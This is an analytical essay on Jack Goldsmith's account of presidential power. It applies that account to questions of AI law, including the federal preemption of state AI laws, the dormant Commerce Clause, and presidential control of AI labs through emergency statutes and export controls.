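# Jack Goldsmith on executive power and the constitutional law of AI

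## Goldsmith's career and his account of presidential power

Jack Goldsmith is a professor at Harvard Law School who writes about the legal powers of the American presidency. For less than a year under President George W. Bush, he ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which issues opinions on what the law allows the executive branch to do. He is best known for withdrawing the office's opinions on the interrogation of terrorism suspects. His work bears on three questions about artificial intelligence: whether the states may regulate it, how far the president can control the companies that build it (as in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic), and how AI affects the president's control of the government itself. He has said fairly little about AI directly. Most of it is in two long conversations, one with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in December 2025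 and one with the writer Sebastian Mallaby, which Goldsmith's newsletter Executive Functions published in May 2026. His remarks draw on a much older theory of how presidents gain power and what stops them, which grew out of his time at OLC.

Goldsmith entered government as a conservative academic. According to his website, *Jack Goldsmith*, he had clerked for Justice Anthony Kennedy and taught law at Virginia and Chicago before he became special counsel at the Defense Department in 2002. He and his friend John Yoo were then leading proponents of the view that international human-rights standards have no place in American courts, Jeffrey Rosen wrote in *Conscience of a Conservative* (2007). Goldsmith inherited Yoo's interrogation opinions when he took over the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) in 2003.

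The opinions, dated August 2002 and March 2003, underpinned the CIA's harsh questioning of al-Qaeda suspects. ABA Journal's *Lawyer Who Withdrew 'Torture Memos' Speaks Out* reports that Goldsmith thought they rested on a view of executive power that ignored the need for support from Congress and the courts. He withdrew both and resigned in 2004, hoping his departure would make the withdrawal last. The withdrawal's practical effect is debatable. In remarks included in Human Rights First's *Withdrawing the Torture Memos* (2007), Yoo said that as far as he knew, no policy or technique changed. Goldsmith moved to Harvard and co-founded Lawfare, a website on law and national security. He later started Executive Functions, a newsletter and podcast about the presidency, with Bob Bauer, Barack Obama's former White House counsel.

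### Where a president's power comes from

Article II of the Constitution, which creates the presidency, is short. It vests "the executive Power" in the president, makes him commander in chief, and obliges him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, but it is unclear how much these phrases cover. When George Washington proclaimed the United States neutral in Europe's wars in 1793, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, who had co-written the Federalist Papers only a few years earlier, disagreed about whether he had the power to do so. In *The accountable presidency* (2010), Goldsmith thinks both men had plausible arguments and concludes that the founding text alone is a poor guide to the modern office. If he is right, the scope of presidential power also depends on practice, which presidents mostly establish themselves.

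Congress grants the president further powers by statute. Some of these powers are available only after the president declares an emergency. Goldsmith complained in *The Failure of Presidential Reform for a Second Trump Presidency* (2023) that presidents can easily trigger these many emergency powers and keep using them indefinitely.

An executive order gives the president no new power. It is a written instruction to the executive branch, and it draws its authority from a statute, a treaty or the Constitution. Within the government, an order can do a great deal. Harry Truman used one to desegregate the military. Another, Executive Order 13491, barred officials conducting interrogations from relying on anything the Justice Department had written about interrogation law between 11 September 2001 and 20 January 2009, unless the attorney general gave further guidance (Justice Department, 2009).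 A new president can therefore set aside a predecessor's legal opinions by order. An order binds private parties only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. Bauer calls Donald Trump's orders against law firms clearly unlawful, but adds that an order certain to lose in court can still frighten its targets in the meantime.

The usual test for whether a president has gone too far comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson, agreeing with the result, sorted presidential acts by where Congress stood:

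- **Congress has approved.** The president is at his strongest. Bush first set up the Guantánamo military tribunals by his own order; after the Military Commissions Act of 2006 he had a statute behind them.
- **Congress is silent.** The answer is uncertain. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) on his own authority in 1861, and put the question to Congress when it met in special session that July.
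- **Congress is opposed, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here.

Neal Katyal pointed out in *Stochastic Constraint* (2013) that some of Bush's early claims about surveillance and torture also belonged in the last group, because the administration suggested that Article II could override statutes that forbade what it was doing.

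### How the power grows

The president's lawyers are nearly always the first to apply Jackson's test, though he wrote it for judges. In *The Relative Insignificance of the Immunity Holding in Trump v. United States* (2024), Goldsmith traces their authority to Article II. The president must execute the law and therefore has to know what it means, so he has a power to interpret it for the executive branch. He delegates that power to the attorney general, who delegates it to OLC.

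An OLC opinion gives officials legal protection as well as advice. If the office concludes that an action is legal, a later administration will not prosecute officials who relied on that conclusion in good faith, partly because courts regard such a prosecution as a violation of due process. A CIA general counsel called this protection the "golden shield". Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, declined to prosecute anyone who had stayed within the interrogation opinions, even though he thought the opinions appalling.

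These lawyers also reason differently from courts. They follow Supreme Court decisions that are on point, but they also give great weight to what earlier presidents did and to OLC's past opinions, rely as much as they can on passing judicial remarks that favour the president, and then build on each new opinion in the next. Goldsmith's example in 2024 was that year's decision in *Trump v. United States*, which gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. He was less concerned with the immunity than with the Court's sweeping description of powers that Congress cannot restrict, and he predicted that executive branch lawyers would use that description. Five months later, on the podcast *Jack Goldsmith on Trump v. United States and Executive Power* (Rozenshtein, Goldsmith and Patja, 2025), he said that this part of the decision was "supercharging" Trump's new executive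 orders.

Presidents also copy each other's political tactics, and each party returns to power and builds on precedents it protested in opposition. Goldsmith's longest list of examples is in *We have to deal with presidential power* (2025), his New York Times essay reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune. Joe Biden fired a Social Security commissioner protected by statute, and he removed Trump appointees from advisory bodies. His lawyers, defending the advisory-body removals, won rulings that Trump then used to dismiss people on a larger scale. Obama claimed wide discretion not to enforce immigration and marijuana laws, and Trump let TikTok keep operating despite a ban that Congress had passed. Obama's officials threatened universities' federal funds over their rules on sexual assault, and Trump's officials went after the same funds more aggressively and with a weaker legal case, in Goldsmith's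 view.

This account persuasively traces presidential actions to earlier precedents, but it is weaker at explaining their scale. A precedent makes a step easier to defend, but it does not explain why one president takes so many more steps than the last. Goldsmith's explanation for that does not rely on precedent. In *Presidential Power*, a January 2026 podcast, he told the interviewer Lynn Thoman that Trump has ambitions to change the constitutional order itself, mainly by taking complete control of the executive branch.

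### What holds a president back

Goldsmith's first book on the subject, *The Terror Presidency* (2007), is an insider's criticism of Bush's habit of acting alone, though people sometimes mistake it for an argument against strong presidents. The administration relied on "minimal deliberation, unilateral action and legalistic defense", according to a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Conscience Of A Conservative* (2007). Goldsmith told The New York Times that Bush could have had everything he wanted, and on a firmer footing, by reaching out to other institutions, in an interview excerpted in Opinio Juris' *NY Times Profiles Jack Goldsmith* (2007). His main opponent inside the administration was David Addington, Vice President Cheney's lawyer, who held that the Constitution empowers the president to do whatever he thinks necessary to prevent an attack. Goldsmith thought that consent from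 the other branches makes a president stronger, and his model was Lincoln, who acted first in 1861 and then went to Congress for approval.

In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Goldsmith argued that the other branches had imposed the bargain that Bush refused, making the presidency both unprecedentedly powerful and unprecedentedly accountable. Presidents who once wiretapped at will in the name of national security now needed a secret court's approval, and they had to report covert operations to Congress. Inspectors general audited the agencies, reporters and advocacy groups investigated them, and judges heard detention cases they would once have avoided. The CIA had more than a hundred lawyers, and the Defense Department had more than ten thousand. Goldsmith called this arrangement a "synopticon", a system in which many people watch one. His best evidence was that Obama kept most of the Bush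 counterterrorism policies he had campaigned against. Goldsmith argued that by 2009 Congress and the courts had already revised those policies and approved what was left.

Goldsmith had also seen a check on presidential power work firsthand. In 2004 the Justice Department concluded that about half of Stellar Wind, a secret programme of warrantless surveillance, was inconsistent with criminal law. Bush, on his White House counsel's advice, declared the whole programme lawful anyway. Very senior officials prepared to resign, and the White House backed down. Fear of prosecution was one of the officials' main reasons, and it constrained Bush because a president can do very little without subordinates.

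Katyal, who had defended the Obama administration in national-security cases, thought *Power and Constraint* was far too complacent. He argued that most of its checks operate after the president has acted, which gives the president a large first-mover advantage because he can claim as much power as he dares and any dispute starts from that claim. Congress, in Katyal's view, is slow and often lacks current intelligence. He considered the courts' rulings against the government after 2001 a historical anomaly and did not expect them to continue. He also thought a popular president could set precedents for less trustworthy successors to use.

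Goldsmith answered that checks imposed after one president acts also restrain later presidents, who consider how Congress and the courts treated the last one who tried before deciding whether to act. Madison's design also relied largely on reaction, since it expected each branch to resist encroachments by the others. Moving first can also backfire if overreach provokes tighter limits than existed before.

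The reply is good as long as somebody does push back. If a president expects no rebuke, Katyal's picture is accurate. Goldsmith's later account of precedents passing from president to president is hard to distinguish from Katyal's warning.

### The first boat strike

On 2 September 2025 the American military carried out a lethal strike on a speedboat in the southern Caribbean. The administration alleged that the boat was carrying drugs and members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang it had designated a terrorist organisation. In his letter to Congress, Trump cited no statute, relying only on Article II and his responsibility to protect Americans and American interests abroad.

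Goldsmith analysed the strike the following week in Bauer and Goldsmith's *Fateful Lawyering in the Trump Administration*. He said it was a new assertion of power because the United States was not otherwise in an armed conflict with the gang. But the lawyers' method of extending the language of an earlier precedent to new facts was familiar. Presidents had been widening their power to use force against terrorists since 2001. The terrorist designation did not trigger Article II by itself, since the president still had to identify a national interest, but OLC's opinions define such interests so broadly that this was not hard. On domestic law, Goldsmith called the president's reading "not a crazy interpretation" and also a "fateful step". He doubted that any serious lawyer would call the strike self-defence under international law.

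Other lawyers disagreed with Goldsmith about how close the case was. Marty Lederman, for example, set out in Just Security the "many ways" in which he thought the strike was unlawful. They differed partly because Goldsmith was mostly describing what the executive branch's own legal opinions will support. He told Thoman that what the Constitution actually requires on the use of force is very contested.

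Bauer then asked what would stop a president from using the same reasoning against a domestic organisation, such as one in Chicago. Goldsmith said the question was too hard to answer, but he tried. He said the law almost certainly requires the president to use the police at home. But Bush's lawyers had debated the point over José Padilla, a terrorism suspect whom the government seized as he arrived in the United States, and had found it surprisingly difficult. No Supreme Court decision forbids applying the reasoning domestically. Goldsmith said he could write a memo concluding that this was unlawful, and that somebody else could write one concluding the opposite.

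Courts have never played a robust part in deciding whether a president may use force abroad in the first place; they leave that to Congress and the president. Congress is supposed to police such decisions, but it was "out of commission". Judges would get involved if the military used force inside the country, and Goldsmith expected public tolerance to run out sooner there as well. Abroad, he thought, the expansion of presidential power ends "only when the American people say it ends", through elections or pressure on Congress. But Americans, in his view, are largely indifferent to force overseas when the dead are foreigners.

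### How far his confidence has fallen

In his *Response to Samuel Moyn on "Power and Constraint"* (2012), Goldsmith denied that the book had found the ideal level of constraint. But he thought the system worked, and he still thought so well into Trump's first term, when he told Conversations with Bill Kristol that there was "a happy story to tell about legal checks and balances", though he acknowledged that things could still go wrong.

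*After Trump* (2020), which he wrote with Bauer, proposed legal reforms to repair the presidency. By May 2023, few of the reforms he thought necessary had happened. Congress had rewritten the rules for counting electoral votes and given inspectors general some protection from dismissal. It had not reformed emergency powers, closed the gaps that let presidents install unconfirmed loyalists, or made it a crime to use a pardon as a bribe. Goldsmith added that even the full set of reforms would have limited effect against a defiant president. He and Bauer had written in the book that checks on the president ultimately depend on whom Americans elect and how hard they press other officials to resist abuse.

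Goldsmith has changed his mind most about the checks inside the executive branch. In September 2024 he still described subordinates' fear of prosecution as a powerful restraint, though one that OLC opinions and pardons could get around. Eight months later he wrote that Trump had comprehensively eliminated the legal and norm-based checks within the branch. In the boat-strike conversation he said the administration had organised itself to prevent the candid legal advice Bauer was hoping for, which is roughly the kind that had worked in 2004. By October 2026, according to the episode notes to Bauer and Goldsmith's *Executive Functions Chat*, he was predicting that Trump would issue thousands of pardons. If those pardons cover the officials who carried out Trump's orders, little of the fear of prosecution will remain.

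He has also grown more pessimistic about Congress. In 2010 he found it hard to say whether the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which sought to limit presidents' unilateral use of force, had restrained them much, and he noted that every president had complied with its reporting rules. In 2026 he called the resolution "an utter failure". In a 2025 essay he held out some hope for the Supreme Court, but he no longer thought judicial review and ordinary legislation were enough. He urged Americans to consider a constitutional amendment, though he admitted that the bar to one was "extremely high".

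Some checks on presidential power have held. In November 2026, Goldsmith and Bauer discussed why Trump's attempt to interfere in that month's elections had failed. Bauer argued that the legal theory behind it was bad and that the courts repeatedly ruled against the administration. Both men noted that Trump's political weakness also contributed. In Republican and Democratic states alike, the elections were run by state and local officials, who do not work for the president.

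## State AI laws, federal preemption and the dormant Commerce Clause

By June 2026, many state legislators were writing rules on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). Congress had passed no general AI law. Trump wants the states to stop, but he has no power to command their legislators or repeal their laws.

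Congress can preempt a state law, which means displacing it with valid federal law, either by saying so in a statute or by passing a statute with which the state law conflicts. A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only under authority that a statute gives it. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* points out that courts often want a clear statement from Congress before they let an agency override the states on matters that states have traditionally handled. Even where Congress has not acted, a court can strike down a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that judges have long read into the Constitution's grant to Congress of power over interstate commerce. The rule bars states from discriminating against that commerce or unduly burdening it.

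An executive order does none of this by itself, because it only tells officials to use powers they already have. Even *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, a sympathetic guide to Trump's order on state AI laws, stresses that the order creates no new preemption. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about presidents, but agencies could preempt these laws if Congress authorized them to.

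### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

Opponents of state AI regulation first asked Congress to block it. In 2025 they put a ten-year ban on such regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill, and later offered to cut it to five years. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Congress then declined to put a similar moratorium into the annual defence bill, as Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) recounts.

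On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that pursued the same goal without Congress. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* lists the order's main instructions. The attorney general was to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws on Commerce Clause, preemption or other grounds. The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should challenge. Departments were also to look for discretionary grants they could withhold from states with such laws.

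The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement about state laws against algorithmic discrimination. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), the order's theory is that these laws make companies alter "truthful outputs" and so require deception that federal law forbids. ZwillGen notes that this reverses earlier FTC guidance, which treated biased algorithms as a legal risk for the companies using them. The firm adds that the order exempts child-safety protections from the preemption effort.

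Each of these steps needs legal authority from outside the order. The task force can sue, but a judge must agree with it, and the states may object that the federal government is the wrong plaintiff. Mondaq's *White House Issues One Rule Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* notes that the plaintiffs in dormant Commerce Clause cases have usually been private companies that can show an economic injury. The FCC's authority covers particular kinds of communications providers, and Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* argues that AI developers are not among them. Harvard Law Review explains that Congress must have authorised any condition on federal grants, that the condition must relate to the programme's purpose, and that states must be able to see clearly what they are agreeing to.

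Under Jackson's test from the steel-seizure case, the funding threat appears to be the weakest part. Truman's seizure was vulnerable partly because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize strike-bound plants. Suing a state is ordinary work for the Justice Department. Withholding broadband money because of a state's AI laws is closer to what Truman did, since the Senate rejected its own version of the moratorium, which used broadband money as leverage.

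Like Trump's orders against law firms, this one can work without holding up in court, because a state that fears losing its grants may drop a bill. An article in Lawfare, not by Goldsmith, similarly describes the order as a way to sidestep the preemption question by coordinating agencies and attaching conditions to funding.

### The fight so far

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that legal experts doubted from the start that the order would survive in court. It has not stopped the states from regulating AI, and Levy found that they did so increasingly in the six months after it. Their bills had become narrower, but not necessarily because of Trump. Governors had already vetoed or derailed several broad bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems, because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry.

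Colorado had passed the best-known law against algorithmic discrimination and then repealed it. The Trump administration's July 2026 proposal against state AI laws still singled out the Colorado law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of people's intimate parts that were not in the original picture. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed. The judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*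 lists only a First Amendment claim, so the courts will probably not address interstate commerce in this case.

Proposals in Congress have differed on whether to preempt state AI laws. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan has since revised her proposal. By early December none of the three main bills on frontier AI would have overridden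 stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the Congress that takes office in January 2027 want stricter regulation, but a bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. For now the state laws stand unless a court strikes them down.

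### Goldsmith's case for local law on the internet

Goldsmith does not appear to have published anything on the moratorium or the December order. He has written a great deal about an earlier version of the dispute, over whether local governments could regulate the internet at all.

In the 1990s many people thought governments could not regulate the internet. David Johnson and David Post argued in 1996 that because governments cannot stop electronic communications from crossing their borders, they cannot claim a right to regulate the internet to protect their citizens from harm that starts elsewhere. Goldsmith and the law professor Tim Wu answered in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that users, companies, equipment and bank accounts are all in some country, even if data crosses borders easily, and that governments control the network by putting pressure on whichever of these are within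 reach.

Their main example is a French case against Yahoo. In 2000 a French court ordered the company to keep French users away from its auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which were illegal in France. Yahoo said it could not tell which users were French. Three experts consulted by the court estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of them from their internet addresses, and about 90 percent if it also asked users to declare their nationality. The judge threatened a fine of 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo had a subsidiary and assets in France, and it soon dropped Nazi items from its auctions everywhere. The case shows that a country can make a foreign website obey its law, and that a company may find it easiest to apply one country's rule worldwide. Opponents of state AI laws worry about the same effect.

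Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, another law professor, later applied the argument to the American states. Courts had used three tests to decide whether a state law violates the dormant Commerce Clause. A law usually fails if it favors in-state businesses over out-of-state ones. If it treats them alike, it faces the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which it stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Some courts also struck down laws for extraterritorial reach, meaning that in practice they controlled conduct in other states.

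The early internet cases relied heavily on that last test. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law against sending minors sexual material online. The judge reasoned that a website could not shut out New Yorkers, so New York was in effect regulating every website in the country.

Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *State Regulation of Online Behavior*, reply first that the facts have changed. Websites can now work out where a user is, which is called geolocation, and they do it constantly for their own purposes. Netflix shows *Rick and Morty* in Britain but not in the United States because its licences differ. Betting sites admit only users in places where they hold a licence. In a 2020 survey of 871 companies by a marketing association, 95 percent used location-based services. (The association promotes location-based marketing, so the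 figure may be on the high side.)

They then argue that a company that can tell its users apart by state should be treated like any national chain. McDonald's writes different franchise contracts for different states, and nobody thinks the cost makes the state laws unconstitutional. A federal appeals court treated CNN the same way in 2014, when California wanted captions on its online videos. The court found that CNN could turn on captions for visitors from California and leave the site unchanged for everyone else.

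A state law also does not violate the dormant Commerce Clause merely because it disrupts the way a company prefers to organise its business. Amazon makes outside sellers set one national price, so when Kentucky limited price rises during emergencies, the sellers argued that Kentucky was setting prices for the whole country. An appeals court rejected that argument because Amazon's own policy had caused the problem. Goldsmith and Volokh trace the principle to *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let Maryland ban oil producers from running petrol stations.

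Geolocation makes mistakes, and users can evade it with software that hides their location. Goldsmith and Volokh think this matters little if the state excuses companies that make reasonable efforts. They conclude that courts should seldom strike down state internet laws for reaching too far beyond the state's borders. But they write that Congress "may choose to homogenize the rules for internet activity by preempting state law". On this reasoning, Congress was at least the right place for supporters of the 2025 moratorium to seek it.

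### Pork and the Supreme Court

Weeks after the article appeared, the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. Producers in other states said the ban forced them to rebuild their farms, but they lost. All nine justices agreed that the Constitution contains no separate rule against state laws with effects outside the state. Many state laws, perhaps most, have such effects. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023) welcomed the decision in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* because it largely matched what they had argued. Some lower courts had used a related test to strike down laws that subject companies to inconsistent state rules, and Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that this test can survive the decision.

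The justices split over *Pike* balancing. Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought that judges cannot weigh a moral benefit against a financial cost. Gorsuch and Thomas also joined Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan in concluding that the producers had not alleged the kind of harm *Pike* requires. These four reasoned that a producer could improve conditions for all its pigs, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there, and that the Constitution does not protect its preferred method of operation. Goldsmith and Volokh treat the four-justice opinion as controlling because its grounds are narrower.

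The justices' votes are less reassuring for the states than the result. A majority, including some of the dissenters, thought courts can still apply *Pike* balancing. A different majority thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because no single majority believed both. The controlling opinion also left open the possibility of a challenge based on better facts, so an AI company with stronger evidence of harm might do better than the producers did.

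### Two kinds of AI law

Goldsmith and Volokh wrote about websites and social media, so applying their reasoning to AI requires some extrapolation. It extends easily to a law that requires a chatbot to tell users in the state that they are talking to a machine. The company can check roughly where a user is and show the notice only where the law requires it. If the company shows everyone the notice because that is simpler, the Kentucky case suggests that the company, not the state, is responsible for that choice.

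*The Dormant Commerce Clause and Internet User Protections*, part of The Volokh Conspiracy's serialisation of a draft of the article, describes a close precedent for requiring chatbot notices. A California court upheld limits on health claims for water-treatment devices, partly because a seller could easily tell Californian customers at the checkout page that the state had not certified its product. Providing a chatbot notice is hardly more difficult. The requirement might still violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, but Goldsmith and Volokh set that question aside.

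California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, is a harder case. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. A lab trains one model at enormous cost and serves it in every state. The lab can use geolocation to identify users in California, but that does not give it a differently trained model to serve them.

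The nearest thing in the 2023 article is a hypothetical in which a social network bans people with criminal records from part of its site and Wisconsin forbids such discrimination. Goldsmith and Volokh think the law is clearly valid if it covers only conversations between people in Wisconsin. If it also requires that Wisconsin users be able to talk to people in Iowa, it changes what Iowans see. They call this version "harder" but still think the argument for it is powerful. They would also let a court intervene when obeying one state's law means breaking another's, but not when such a conflict is merely possible.

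SB 53 has a good chance of surviving under this approach, mostly because it demands little. It requires labs to write and publish documents, which can be the same for the whole country, but does not tell them how to train a model. Many of the labs are also based in California, so the state is regulating companies on its own territory, as *Who Controls the Internet?* says governments have always done. The pork decision also helps, because it upheld a law about how producers in other states had made a product before it reached California. LawAI, a legal research group, likewise predicts that the best-known state laws on frontier safety would survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge.

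A stricter law, such as a ban on any model whose developer had not used a particular training method, would be more vulnerable. A pork producer could keep separate herds, but a lab could hardly afford to train a separate model for each state, so it would have to change the model for everyone or leave that state's market. The pork decision seems to allow a state to impose that choice, but the burden would be much heavier than the one the farmers described. Goldsmith and Volokh cite a California Supreme Court opinion suggesting that a law might go too far if it required a company to change how it treats customers elsewhere and that burden clearly outweighed the local benefit. Geolocation would not help the state here. Its defence would rest on *Exxon* and the pork decision, and on how much safer the training method made its residents.

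Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, presses this point. The Center for American Progress traces the task force's legal theory to an argument the firm published in September 2025. The firm would let states punish harmful uses of AI within their borders but leave the development of models to Congress, because rules on development impose costs across the whole country. But the dormant Commerce Clause does not distinguish between making a product and using it. California's pork law concerned farming methods, and it survived. Costs in other states count under *Pike*, but a company has to prove that a particular law's costs are clearly excessive, not just that states have different rules. Congress could write the firm's distinction into law, and the June 2026 draft would have done so for three years.

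Harvard Law Review's essay supports the states on the same grounds. It also cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages and recognised how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. That was a First Amendment case, so it supports Goldsmith and Volokh's factual claims better than their reading of the Commerce Clause. The essay's claim that state AI laws do not force companies into uniform national designs is less convincing. It is true of a chatbot notice and roughly true of SB 53, but would not be true of a rule about training.

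*Dormant commerce clause constraints on social media regulation* argues that no state should be able to interfere substantially with how people in other states talk to each other, and that using geolocation to avoid this creates privacy problems. Goldsmith and Volokh's evidence that companies already track their users addresses the concern about cost, but it does little to address the privacy concern, because a law that assumes tracking gives companies another reason to continue it.

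## Presidential control of AI companies

Goldsmith argued in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, his May 2026 conversation with Sebastian Mallaby, that federal control of the most powerful AI models "seems inevitable". The models are quickly becoming more dangerous, private companies own them, and the United States is competing with China to build them. He concluded that the government "cannot afford not to, in some sense, own this technology", explaining that he meant control rather than legal ownership. He later added the familiar argument that the government has to supply public goods and deal with the harms companies impose on others. He did not know what form control would take, and he expressly set aside whether it would be legal.

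Mallaby, who had just published a biography of Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, thought the previous few weeks had proved Goldsmith right. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The Trump administration had previously shown little interest in regulation, but the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, now wanted bank heads warned and planned to raise the subject at a summit with Xi Jinping. Mallaby thought officials mainly feared chaos at home, such as a banking collapse, while Goldsmith thought they were worried about China as well.

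This explains well why any president will want control, but it leaves open whether Congress or the president would exercise it. "Control" could also mean anything from a safety test to a veto over every release.

Several frontier labs have asked for regulation, but Goldsmith doubts that they all mean it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for it in testimony, and Goldsmith said "I don't believe he really thought that". A company building something dangerous benefits from asking, because it can point to the request if something goes wrong. Goldsmith also noted that a lot of Silicon Valley money had gone to support Trump, who then adopted a hands-off policy. Mallaby answered that investors such as Marc Andreessen have different interests from the people who run the labs. He agreed that Altman was probably insincere by now, but he thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was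 the lab leader most likely to choose safety under pressure. He also cited Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in Biden's White House, who recalled the labs urging the government to act.

### What the emergency statutes allow

Without new legislation, a president's power over AI companies depends on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets him demand information about what industry can produce.

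Biden used the information power in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. A company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model from theft and how the model performed in safety tests. The order did not require companies to get permission, so a company that reported an alarming result could still release the model. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

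Mallaby told Goldsmith that Bessent had reportedly suggested something like requisitioning Mythos. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president who simply took over a lab today would be in roughly the same position as Truman when he seized the steel mills.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden's order also relied on such an emergency when it told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training large models. But IEEPA does not cover an American lab's sale to an American customer if no foreigner has an interest in it.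 It also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A lab could argue that the exemption covers what its model writes.

Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on most of the world. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3, holding that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The decision suggests that the Court would be sceptical of a president who claimed a general power over AI companies under the same statute. It does less to address Goldsmith's older complaint that presidents can declare emergencies too easily, because it concerned what a president may do after declaring one.

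### Chips, China and a treaty

Export controls give the president more discretion. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual rulemaking procedures and from ordinary judicial review, so the department can act fast and companies have few ways to challenge its decisions in court.

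The Biden administration used export controls in 2022 to keep advanced chips from China. Mallaby at first supported the policy but has since changed his mind. He told Goldsmith that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk under both Biden and Trump, to perhaps six months. Goldsmith replied that he had always thought the aim was to slow China down, and he could not see how removing the controls would help America keep its lead. Mallaby conceded that six months with a model like Mythos might be long enough to repair America's systems before China had an equivalent. Goldsmith added that it would also be "enough to compromise all of their systems".

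Goldsmith was more convincing in this exchange. A narrowing gap does not show that the chip controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them. Mallaby's stronger argument was that the controls make it harder for Washington to get help it needs from Beijing. Chinese labs publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, and criminals and terrorists will use them. Goldsmith summarised the bargain as one in which America would supply chips and China would stop releasing open-weight models.

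Mallaby based his plan for a wider agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which made international inspection a condition of access to civilian nuclear power. Under his plan, inspectors would track the large clusters of chips on which companies train powerful models, and nobody would release open weights. In return, other countries would get access to advanced models they could adapt to their own languages and cultures.

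Goldsmith was sceptical of an AI treaty between the United States and China. The nuclear treaty had a fairly simple subject, and some countries still never joined it and built weapons. An AI treaty might have to cover chips, data, data centres, know-how and models. Inspectors would have to look deep inside private companies in both countries, and almost everything they found would have harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. Even if both governments kept their promises, he did not see how the agreement would restrain other governments or private groups. The technology was also moving so fast that he thought it "inconceivable" that anyone could conclude such a treaty in the foreseeable future.

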